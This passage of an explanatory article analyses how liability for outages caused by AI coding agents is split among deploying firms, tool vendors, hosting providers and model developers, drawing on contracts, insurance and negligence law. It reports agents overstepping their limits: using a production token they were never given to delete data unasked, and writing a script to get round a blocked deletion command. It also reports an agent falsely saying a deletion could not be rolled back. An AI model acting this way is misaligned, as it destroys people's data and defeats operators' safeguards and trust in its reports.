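The unequal weights come from an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). A bank employee whose leg was weak from childhood polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court held the bank liable for all of the £53,945 for the fall. It assigned a quarter of the £112,008 for the amputation to the bank and three quarters to the hospital trust, because the doctors were much more responsible for the amputation.

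Hours are a crude measure of harm, though. If the agent deletes the swimming pools' database at midnight and the pools open at seven, the first hour of the outage does almost no harm. Nearly all the loss comes from the later hours, which a working undo would have prevented.

### The case against the deploying firm

The deploying firm chose the agent and decided what it could access. The firm can also take precautions without waiting for a supplier, and those precautions keep working if it switches models or hosting companies. Orosz says the engineer who sets no guardrails is responsible, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the PocketOS outage partly to a decision to give an agent access to production.

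"Decision" may be too strong a word in that case. According to Crane, the agent was working in staging and found the production token by itself, so PocketOS made production access possible without deciding to grant it.

Segal (2026) replies more generally, in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, that the person nearest an AI accident, such as a doctor or a loan officer, often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over risks that arise among developers, platforms and opaque models. A small firm that buys a coding agent can be in the same position, because it can't inspect the model and may not know what its hosting company's access tokens allow.

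This reply is persuasive for hidden dangers but weak for ordinary ones. PocketOS could reasonably have misunderstood the token, but it didn't need to understand AI to know that it should keep important data in two places.

### The case against the tool vendor

Crane calls Cursor the most heavily marketed tool in its category and argues that PocketOS had set it up just as vendors tell developers to. Crane also mentions a user who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, an operating system and personal data. If those reports are accurate, Cursor had reason to know that its safeguards could fail badly.

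Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, says only that its guardrails "can stop" destructive commands, which is not a guarantee. Such guardrails are also hard to build. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev recalls a post about an agent whose operator had blocked a common deletion command. The agent wrote a short Python program that deleted the files anyway. The story is second-hand, but any filter that looks for particular commands can be bypassed in the same way.

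If reliable guardrails are expensive or impossible to build, the vendor probably isn't the party that can prevent an outage at the lowest cost, which is a reason to assign it less responsibility. But a vendor that knows its guardrails are easy to get around shouldn't encourage customers to rely on them in production, and it bears more responsibility if it does.

### The case against the infrastructure provider

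One change by the provider can protect every customer, whichever agent they use, including from mistakes by tired engineers. Crane made this argument against Railway, which then added an undo feature within days. That speed suggests the change didn't take much work.

Abdelwahab's reply for Railway also supports some of the criticism of the company. He wrote that agents had been building on Railway "for a while now", and that what they do matches what people ask for less closely than it would with a human. He added that an agent often misses the difference between production and staging, and tends to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He published this after the deletion, so it doesn't prove that Railway had considered it beforehand. But if Railway had already noticed this behavior, it had a good reason to make its API more forgiving sooner.

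Providers can argue, as Railway did, that customers rely on them to carry out authenticated requests. Delaying a request can also cause problems, for instance when a customer needs to erase personal data promptly. If every provider offered an undo, some firms would probably give their agents even more freedom.

These arguments did little to excuse the missing undo in Railway's case, because it had already accepted the costs of one on its website.

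### The case against the model developer

Tool vendors can add instructions and filters, but only the model developer can train away the model's tendency to act without asking. Segal would move liability towards whoever is best placed to observe, evaluate and govern the risk at scale. Signs that a party is well placed include control over the model's training data, architecture and monitoring systems, and a view of the risk across a whole population of users. Segal's case studies are medical AI, self-driving cars and credit decisions. With coding agents, the model developer shows most of these signs, although the tool vendor may see more of what the agent does.

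A model developer can sometimes prevent more data loss than a single hosting company can. Suppose agents wrongly delete 1,000 databases a year, spread evenly across ten hosting companies. An undo feature at one company could recover about 100 of them. If all the agents run on one developer's model, and better training cuts its mistakes by 60%, the training would prevent 600 deletions.

If all ten hosting companies let customers undo deletions, they can recover nearly all 1,000 databases, along with those that people delete by mistake. Training makes bad actions rarer but doesn't limit the damage when they happen. The model's developer also can't know which of a customer's access tokens are dangerous. Having the model ask before every step won't work either, because its operator will soon stop reading the questions.

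Orosz places responsibility on the engineer who controls a particular setup, whereas Segal places it on whoever controls the general risk. Each is right about a different failure, so the developer should be responsible for how often its model takes actions that nobody requested, and the firm and its hosting company should be responsible for how much one such action can destroy.

### How would this divide the PocketOS outage?

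Most of the harm came from the length of the outage, so the parties that controlled recovery should bear more of the responsibility than they would if the deletion had done all the damage at once.

Based on public facts, a reasonable estimate would give Railway 50% of the responsibility, PocketOS 25%, Cursor 15% and Anthropic 10%. These figures are judgements that could be off by ten points, though the order is somewhat more certain.

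Railway bears the most responsibility because one modest change would have prevented most of the harm. At least one of its employees also knew that another customer had just lost a database through the same command, and PocketOS waited two days for a recovery that seems to have taken half an hour.

PocketOS is the second most responsible, mainly because its newest copy of its data outside Railway's reach was three months old. It is less to blame for leaving the token where the agent could find it, since Railway admits that its own process didn't make the token's power obvious. Cursor bears some responsibility because it advertised protection against this kind of accident, but it isn't clear that its guardrails were on.

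Anthropic knew that the model sometimes took tokens it hadn't been given, and released it anyway. Anthropic gets the smallest share of responsibility because it published that finding and had no control over the recovery. Someone who agrees with Segal would give Anthropic a much larger share, and someone who agrees with Orosz would give PocketOS the largest.

The estimate also depends on facts that are missing or disputed. The table shows how the estimate might change if each fact were settled in a particular way.

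| If it turned out that... | Railway | PocketOS | Cursor | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new emerges | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts despite a clear warning | 45% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| The prompts were on, and Cursor sent the request without asking | 40% | 15% | 35% | 10% |
| PocketOS knew the token could delete production data | 35% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
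| Railway staff knew on Friday that they could restore the data, and didn't act | 65% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

The second and third rows differ only in how PocketOS had set up Cursor and whether Cursor followed those settings. Cursor's share rises from 5% to 35%, and PocketOS's falls from 40% to 15%. Railway's share changes less, because Railway controlled the API and the recovery whatever Cursor did. A settings file and a session log would probably be enough to tell which row applies, but neither PocketOS nor Cursor has published them.

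The last row needs the strongest proof. Slow support usually comes from poor organisation. It would be much worse if someone knew that the data was safe and let PocketOS's customers go without it, but the public record doesn't show that anyone did. The rental businesses get no share of the responsibility in any row.

### What if the operator removed the safeguards?

Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost a production database in early 2026 while using Claude Code. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), attributes the loss to overreliance on the AI and insufficient safeguards. The record's text is AI-generated, but Grigorev's own account agrees with it.

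Grigorev was setting up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment. Terraform keeps a "state" file listing the equipment it manages. To save money, Grigorev wanted the new site to share some of the old site's equipment. Claude advised using a separate Terraform project, but he overruled it.

The rest of the accident, as he told it to Rootly, went like this:

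1. Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no existing equipment and planned to create about a hundred items, when he expected five or six.
2. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission checks, so it had begun creating them before he finished reading the plan. He stopped it.
3. Grigorev told Claude to delete only the new items and not to touch production. Meanwhile he copied the real state file across from the old laptop.
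4. Claude unpacked that file into the folder it was working in, and he didn't notice. Terraform's list now described the production system.
5. Claude suggested a single command, "terraform destroy", instead of deleting the items one by one. This seemed sensible to Grigorev, and the command deleted everything on the list.

The nightly backups disappeared with the database. AWS, which hosted the site, still had a hidden copy, but Grigorev had to buy a more expensive support plan before he could report the problem. AWS replied within 40 minutes and took 24 hours to make the copy available.

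The coder whose database an AI agent destroyed told Rootly, "I don't think Claude is to blame." *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had earlier written that he "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish.

Grigorev is right to accept most of the responsibility. Claude had warned him about the shared setup, the permission checks were available, and he teaches Terraform. He also went along with the destructive command, though it's unclear from the interview how firmly he agreed to it. In one place he recalls thinking "let's nuke it", and in another he says he saw the command running and didn't stop it. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, deleted a disk without being asked to touch it, using a token it hadn't been given for the job.

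Grigorev accepted the blame, but others may deserve some too. He had told Claude to leave production alone. Claude then put the production state file in its working folder and proposed a command that destroys everything listed in that file. A careful human assistant would have pointed out that the command would destroy production. Anthropic supplied both the model and the tool, so no other company shares responsibility for Claude's part in the failure.

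AWS is partly responsible for how long the outage lasted. Grigorev was surprised to learn that deleting a managed database also deletes its backups, and he had no quick way to reach the people who could restore the hidden copy. But the firm had also not turned on Terraform's protection against destroying a resource or AWS's protection against deletion. Grigorev has since added both, along with a nightly backup independent of both the database and Terraform.

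Grigorev bears perhaps three quarters of the responsibility for his outage, compared with a quarter for PocketOS in its own. PocketOS's share would be that high only if several of the disputed facts were resolved against it. Grigorev also worked alone, so no employer had chosen the tool for him or pressed him to use it. An engineer who turned off the same checks to meet a manager's target for AI use could fairly put part of the blame on the manager.

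## What do the contracts between the parties say about who pays?

A supplier can be half responsible for an outage and still owe almost none of the compensation, because software and hosting companies' contracts limit what customers can claim. Most small firms accept those limits by clicking a button.

### Why do customers ask the deploying firm first?

Suppose a firm sells booking software to garages, and a coding agent deletes the firm's database. The garages have a contract with the firm but not with its suppliers, so they ask the firm for compensation. The firm can then try to recover the money from the agent's vendor and the infrastructure provider. It often has no contract with the model developer, because it uses the model through the vendor's product.

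The firm may have limited its own liability too. If each garage pays $3,000 a year and can claim at most a year's fees, a garage that loses $8,000 bears the other $5,000 itself.

Claims followed this path after July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. No AI agent was involved, but Delta was in the same position as a deploying firm whose supplier fails. Gizmodo reports that a federal judge allowed passengers to sue Delta for refusing them full refunds. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge also let Delta's customers pursue some claims that the court had earlier dismissed. But a group of people who sued CrowdStrike directly lost, and on 20 May the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against them in one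 sentence, without giving reasons.

### What do the suppliers promise?

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that buy its models directly. They took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Anysphere's undated *Master Services Agreement* covers companies that order the coding tool Cursor, since renamed Grok Build. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) dates from 29 January. Railway has separate terms for other customers, which may include PocketOS. AWS (2026) last updated its customer agreement on 1 June.

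In the table, a warranty is a promise about how well the product will work, and an indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages.

| | Anthropic | Anysphere | Railway | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty | None; "as is" | Cursor will substantially match its documentation | None on performance; "as is" | None; "as is" |
| Who answers for the agent's actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for its use of the tool and the code it suggests | Customer, for all use of its access | Customer, for all activity in its account, unless AWS broke the contract |
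| Excluded losses | Lost profits, revenue and data | Lost profits, revenue and data | Lost profits and revenue; loss or recovery of data | Lost profits and revenue; the value of stored content; downtime |
| Cap on what the supplier owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault |
| Effect of gross negligence | No stated exception | Removes the cap but not the excluded losses | Removes both | No stated exception |
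| Indemnity from the supplier | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Credits for downtime | None in these terms | None in these terms | 10% to 100% of a month's fees | In separate agreements for some services |

Anysphere, Railway and AWS also make customers responsible for their own backups. Railway adds that customers shouldn't treat its service as the only place they keep their data.

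The suppliers' indemnities cover claims that the customer infringed a copyright or patent by using the product, so none of them covers an outage. The customer's promises to the supplier can be broader. A firm that uses AWS has to indemnify it against claims over the firm's use of the service and against disputes between the firm and its own users. If the garages sued AWS, the software firm might therefore have to pay AWS's legal fees and any damages. Railway's customers similarly agree to indemnify it against claims that result from their own negligence.

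### Which terms deal specifically with agents?

Under the "auto-code execution" clause in Anysphere's agreement, a customer who switches on a feature that runs code without manual review assumes all the risks, including outages and data loss. When the feature is off, a person approves the code, and another clause makes the customer responsible for evaluating the risks of using it. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Anysphere added similar wording about the risks of suggestions to its terms for individual users on 19 June 2025.

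The customer therefore carries most of the risk whichever setting it chooses. The setting matters more if Cursor doesn't follow it. If a customer has set Cursor to require approval before running commands, and it deletes a database without approval, Cursor hasn't worked as its documentation describes. The customer could then claim that Anysphere broke its warranty, but the cap and the excluded losses would still limit what it could recover.

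The hosting company Vercel rewrote its terms for agents in June 2026. Its *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) says that customers are responsible for the actions of Vercel's AI features and of any outside tool they connect, "AI-powered or not". ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Vercel also disclaims liability for any loss from those actions.

This is reasonable for outside tools, since Vercel doesn't control another company's agent and the customer decides what access to give it. It is harder to defend for Vercel's own AI. Vercel argues that the customer's settings determine what the AI may do, but Vercel has much more influence than the customer over how well the AI behaves within those settings.

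Vercel's explanation refers to tools that the customer has given access. An agent that finds a token by itself, as the one at PocketOS did, may not fit that description. AWS's wording leaves less room for argument because it covers everything that happens in the customer's account, whether or not the customer authorised it.

### Who would pay for a $200,000 outage?

Suppose the booking firm's outage lasts 30 hours and costs it $200,000: $120,000 in compensation to the garages, $50,000 in lost sales and $30,000 to rebuild its data. The firm pays $800 a month for Cursor under Anysphere's Master Services Agreement and $2,000 a month to Railway under the enterprise agreement. The agent ran on an Anthropic model, but the firm has no contract with Anthropic. The table assumes that the firm can prove that Anysphere and Railway each broke their contract with it. A breach by Railway would be especially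 hard to prove if Railway had simply carried out a properly authenticated request.

| Supplier | Fees over 12 months | Most the firm could recover | Most it could recover after gross negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anysphere | $9,600 | $9,600 | $120,000 |
| Railway | $24,000 | $24,000 | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | None | Nothing under a contract | Nothing under a contract |

Unless there was gross negligence, the firm recovers at most $33,600 of its $200,000 loss, about 17%, and bears the other $166,400. If it was a quarter responsible for the outage, as PocketOS arguably was for its own, its fair share of the loss would have been $50,000.

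The firm could easily get less than $33,600. The exclusions rule out the lost sales and probably the cost of rebuilding the data, which leaves the compensation paid to the garages. The suppliers would argue that this compensation is a consequential loss, one that results from the customer's particular circumstances and not directly from the breach. All these contracts exclude consequential losses, so the firm would recover nothing if the suppliers won that argument.

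The firm could claim more from a supplier that was grossly negligent. Railway's agreement would then remove both the cap and the exclusions, so the firm could claim its whole loss. Anysphere's would remove only the cap, so the firm still couldn't claim its lost sales or data, and it would have to persuade a court that the $120,000 was a direct loss.

If the firm used AWS instead of Railway, the cap would be based only on the fees for the service at fault. If the database accounted for $500 of the firm's $2,000 monthly bill, the cap would be $6,000, or twelve months of database fees.

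The firm has no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic owes it nothing under contract, though Anysphere might try to recover from Anthropic what it paid the firm. Without gross negligence, that would be at most $9,600, so a low cap in the firm's contract with the vendor also protects the model's developer. The firm could also try to sue Anthropic directly for negligence or a defective product. Anysphere's agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of its model providers, but its liability cap protects only Anysphere and its affiliates.

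Service credits wouldn't help the customer much. They apply only to outages caused by defects in Railway's service, which probably rules out a deletion by the customer's own agent, and the customer has to report the problem within 72 hours of discovering it. Railway aims for 99.5% availability, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. A 30-hour outage lowers availability to 95.8%, for which the credit is 25% of the $2,000 monthly fee, or $500. For an outage of more than 36 hours, the credit would be the full fee.

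### Are such low caps reasonable?

A vendor usually can't know how much a customer's data is worth, but the customer can pay for backups that suit the data's value. Without a cap on liability, the vendor would also have to charge a careful hobbyist for the risks taken by a bank that neglects its safeguards.

Cost alone is a weaker justification for limiting compensation. If one customer in 1,000 lost $200,000 each year, full compensation would cost the vendor an average of $200 per customer. Passing that on would raise a $9,600 annual price by about 2%.

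However, a flaw in a new model could lead agents to delete thousands of databases in the same week, much as one CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world on the same day. At $200,000 each, 5,000 deletions would cost $1 billion. That risk justifies some limit on liability, including a limit on the total for a single event, but it doesn't explain why each customer's limit should be as low as a year's fees.

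### When does a cap fail?

Some caps have exceptions, like those for gross negligence in Anysphere's and Railway's agreements. Gross negligence is roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care, and an ordinary engineering mistake usually falls well short of it. California law, which governs Railway's agreement and Anthropic's terms for American customers, also doesn't let a company contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury.

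Delta is using such arguments against CrowdStrike, which it sued for $500 million in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta either to lose or to win damages in the "single-digit millions of dollars", according to Gizmodo.

In May 2025, Georgia judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The decision quoted CrowdStrike's president, who had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong".

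Delta also claims that CrowdStrike entered its computers without permission. CrowdStrike replied that their contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems. According to ch-aviation, the judge let Delta's claim continue as well, noting its allegation that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates.

Reuters describes the ruling more accurately than Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, because Delta kept the claims most likely to get it past the contract's limits. Transportation Today describes the ruling as a heavy defeat for Delta, but its list of losses includes claims about product liability and unfair business practices that Delta had already withdrawn. The judge did narrow Delta's fraud claim by ruling out anything CrowdStrike said before the two companies signed their contract on 30 June 2022.

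At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The case then moved towards the exchange of evidence and a trial, and apparently no verdict or settlement has been made public since.

A firm suing over a coding agent would need comparable evidence, such as internal messages showing that the vendor knew its approval prompts sometimes failed and released the product anyway. A missing safeguard alone probably wouldn't be enough. Railway had notice of a similar loss eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, but even that seems more like evidence of ordinary carelessness.

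The argument about unauthorised access would be harder to make, because the deploying firm starts the agent and usually gives it access. It is a little more plausible when the agent takes a token meant for something else.

### What can large customers negotiate?

Anysphere offers better terms to companies with a Master Services Agreement than to people who sign up online. The *Terms of Service* for online customers limit what Anysphere owes to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a developer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The online terms also lack the warranty that Cursor will match its documentation, the exception for gross negligence, and the indemnity for intellectual property claims.

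A company with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms. Anysphere's order form overrides its agreement if the two conflict, so a customer can negotiate a different liability cap in the order form. Large software buyers commonly ask for a separate, higher cap on liability for lost data, often several times the annual fees. For agents, it would also be worth asking the vendor to accept responsibility when its tool ignores a permission setting. A hosting company could promise to restore deleted data within a fixed number of hours.

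A small firm can rarely get such changes and has to rely on the supplier's goodwill. Railway restored PocketOS's data, but customers can't count on that if their contract makes them responsible for backups.

Even a customer with bargaining power may recover little. Delta is one of the world's largest airlines, but if CrowdStrike's lawyer is right, it can recover at most about 2% of what it claims.

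### Does insurance pay?

Insurance may be worth far more to a small firm than its claims against suppliers. A cyber policy can cover the firm's own lost income and the cost of restoring data. A professional liability policy, which software firms often call errors and omissions cover, pays claims from customers over a faulty service.

Some cyber policies cover only attacks, while others also cover a "system failure" that involves no attacker. A firm whose own agent deletes its database needs the second kind. The insurer might object that the agent had valid access and carried out its command exactly. The firm could answer that nobody at the firm intended the deletion, so it was much like an engineer's mistake. The outcome would depend on how the policy defines "system failure".

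Suppose the booking firm has both policies, each with a $25,000 deductible, which is the part of a loss the firm bears itself. The cyber policy could pay $55,000 of the $80,000 in lost sales and rebuilding costs. The professional policy could pay $95,000 of the $120,000 in compensation, if the firm legally owed it. Together the policies could pay $150,000, compared with at most $33,600 from the suppliers. The total might be lower, since many cyber policies don't cover income lost in the first several hours.

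Southwest Airlines had to fight for an insurance payment after a system failure disrupted about 475,000 customers. One of its insurers, Liberty, had agreed to pay up to $10 million once losses passed $50 million. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Liberty refused because it thought the covered losses were below that level. In January 2026 a Texas federal court sided with the airline on the meaning of "loss", reading the words "but for" in the policy's definition broadly. The same reading would help a software firm by letting it count costs it wouldn't have had without the outage.

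United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance for the CrowdStrike outage. Seven insurers paid, but Homesite refused to pay its $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing. It argues that others have already fully compensated United, so a further payment would cover the same losses twice (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). Romero (2026) calls this "double recovery" in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*.

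A deploying firm could face the same objection if it settled with a supplier and then claimed the full loss from its insurer. Settling first could also put the insurance payment at risk, because an insurer that pays can usually take over the firm's claim against the supplier, and may refuse to pay if the firm has already given up that claim.

Insurers also began excluding AI from some policies in 2025. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

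The Verisk exclusions probably matter less for outages, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage and usually leave out lost data. An exclusion like Berkley's could cost a firm much more. If the booking firm's professional policy had one, the firm would lose the $95,000 and receive only the $55,000 from its cyber policy. A firm that gives an agent access to production should check both policies for AI exclusions and ask the cyber insurer to confirm in writing that an accidental deletion by the firm's own agent counts as a system failure.

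## What does the law say when the contracts do not settle it?

A liability cap normally binds only the people who agreed to it. The car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS apparently had no contract with Cursor or Railway covering PocketOS's use of their services, so those companies' caps wouldn't normally stop the businesses from suing. But the businesses would need a claim that doesn't depend on a contract, usually negligence.

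### What does a negligence claim have to prove?

Suppose a software firm runs the bookings for a chain of ski-hire shops, and a coding agent deletes the firm's database. The shops sue the hosting company, which deletes data immediately and offers no undo. They have to prove four things:

1. The hosting company owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
2. It breached that duty. Hand's comparison between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss is one test of this.
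3. The breach caused the loss, which wouldn't have happened otherwise.
4. The loss was of a kind that the company could have foreseen.

The shops have a promising case on the last three if other customers had already lost data in the same way and an undo feature would have cost little to build. Duty is harder to establish, because companies generally have to take care not to injure strangers or damage their property, and what the shops lost was a weekend's rental income.

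### Why do lost sales usually not count?

In many countries, a claimant can't recover in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

The English case Spartan Steel v Martin (1972) shows how the rule works. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory, which lost power for about 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for a batch of metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It couldn't recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches during the power cut, because that loss didn't result from damage to its property. The ski shops' missed rentals are like the four batches that the factory never made.

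One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. Another is that businesses can insure themselves or bargain for protection. The second reason is weak for a small shop that can't negotiate with its software supplier and has never heard of the hosting company.

Whether deleted data counts as damaged property could decide many claims. American courts have disagreed about this, mostly in disputes over insurance policies. In American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated programming lost in a power cut as physical damage. In Ward General v. Employers Fire (2003), a California appeals court held that a database lost through human error wasn't a physical loss. Even if a court accepted that data is property, the ski shops might not own what was in their supplier's database.

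There are exceptions. In J'Aire v. Gregory (1979), a contractor hired by an airport's owner was late in renovating a restaurant there. The restaurant had no contract with him, but California's Supreme Court let it sue for lost business. In 2019 the same court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The renovation was meant to benefit that particular restaurant, whereas the gas company had done no comparable work for the nearby businesses.

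A tool vendor that sells to thousands of firms and doesn't know the ski shops exist is more like the gas company. A consultant the software firm hires to rebuild the shops' booking system with an agent is closer to the contractor in J'Aire.

The software firm has a different problem because it has contracts with its suppliers, and courts are reluctant to let a business avoid the terms of a contract by suing for negligence instead. Some countries are less strict. French law, for example, has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss, so a claim over the same outage could succeed in France but have no chance in England.

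### Has a court ruled on a coding agent's outage?

No court appears to have decided yet who is responsible when an AI coding agent causes an outage. The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The policy on another page of the airline's website didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

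Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

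Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because negligent misstatement is an exception to the usual rule. A company that gives customers information, knowing they will rely on it, may have to pay if the information is carelessly wrong. The exception could matter after an outage. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't roll back his deleted database. If a customer had believed such a message and abandoned recoverable data, the resulting loss would be more like Moffatt's than the loss caused by the deletion itself. The vendor's terms might still defeat the claim, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

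A Singapore case, Quoine v B2C2 (2020), involved software that acted unsupervised. Through an oversight, a cryptocurrency exchange lost access to outside market prices, and a customer's trading program sold at roughly 250 times the going rate. The court held that the exchange broke its contract by reversing the trades. To decide whether the customer had known of the mistake, the judges asked what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program followed fixed rules. That approach is hard to apply to a coding agent, since nobody writes the rule that leads it to delete a particular disk.

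In both cases, the court looked for a person or company behind the software. Neither court had to divide a loss among several companies, which a court would have to do after most agent outages.

### How do courts split the damages?

Suppose a court lets a ski-hire business sue over a $100,000 loss, and the jury finds the business 10% at fault for ignoring advice to download its bookings each night. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the software firm and 30% to the tool vendor.

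Under comparative fault, the court deducts the claimant's own share, leaving $90,000. Nguyen and colleagues, whose mock jurors worked with these rules, explain that under contributory negligence a claimant with any fault recovers nothing. Only a few American states still follow that rule. A common compromise bars recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the $90,000, so the firm pays $60,000 and the vendor $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full amount from either defendant, which can then ask the other to repay its share. If both defendants can pay, each usually ends up paying the same amount under either rule.

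The approaches give different results when the software firm is bankrupt. A third approach then divides the firm's unpaid share among everyone else who was at fault, including the claimant, in proportion to their fault. The business was 10% at fault and the vendor 30%, a ratio of one to three, so the business bears $15,000 of the unpaid $60,000 and the vendor bears $45,000.

| Rule, with the software firm bankrupt | Tool vendor pays | Ski-hire business bears |
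| --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Missing share divided in proportion to fault | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |

Some American states impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold. In Spencer v. Johnson, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the threshold was 60%. The jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares because an employer answers for its employee's fault, and the total of 64% made the employer liable for all the damages. In the ski-hire case, the vendor would not be jointly liable under such a threshold because it has only 30% of the fault, and the business would again bear $70,000.

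Joint liability can also hurt a small firm that stays solvent. The ski-hire business knows the software firm and may collect all $90,000 from it. The firm should then get $30,000 back from the vendor. But if their contract caps the vendor's liability at $9,600 and the court applies the cap to this claim, the firm is left paying $80,400, even though it was only 60% at fault.

### Does the EU's new product law cover outages?

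The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the EU market after that date. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

Much of the text suits coding agents. Software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and an AI system's developer is a manufacturer. If a tool vendor builds another company's model into its product, the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Courts judge a product by the safety that the public can expect, allowing for foreseeable misuse, which includes mistakes from "a lack of concentration". That may well cover an engineer who approves the three-hundredth prompt without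 reading it. Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose its records once the claim looks plausible, and presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any of them, and no contract can reduce what they owe the injured person.

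Manufacturers keep some defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that has published figures on its model's destructive actions would have trouble using that defence.

Yet hardly any business outage qualifies. Only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation. The directive excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use even partly for work. Financial loss alone doesn't create liability.

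The exclusion for data was narrower at first. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, left out only data used exclusively for professional purposes. A freelance photographer whose disk held both family pictures and client work could have claimed under that version. The final text excludes any file that the photographer also uses for work, to avoid, in the words of a recital, "litigation in an excessive number of cases".

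The table shows how the final rules apply to some possible victims of an agent's mistake, assuming the agent is defective and reached the market after the start date.

| Victim | Can they claim? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company that loses its production database | No | It isn't a natural person |
| A self-employed ski instructor who loses a client list | No | The data is for work |
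| A traveller who pays more for another hire car | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A student whose agent deletes years of family photographs | Probably, for any loss that national law compensates | The data is private |
| A patient injured because a hospital's records were unavailable | Yes, if the defect caused the injury | The directive covers personal injury |

The student's claim could still be worth little. If a backup exists and restoring it costs nothing, losing the files doesn't automatically count as a material loss, and a court can reduce the award if the student was careless.

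The directive applies to a product only if it first reached the EU market after the start date, and many coding tools have been on sale for years. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new, so a tool that gets a new model in 2027 might count as a new product or as an old one with an update. Courts will have to decide how much change is enough.

A second proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, could have been more useful to businesses. It would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals, made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, and national rules on financial loss would have stayed in place. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.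 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents involving agents, and includes an interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

### What have California and Colorado changed?

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this section, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

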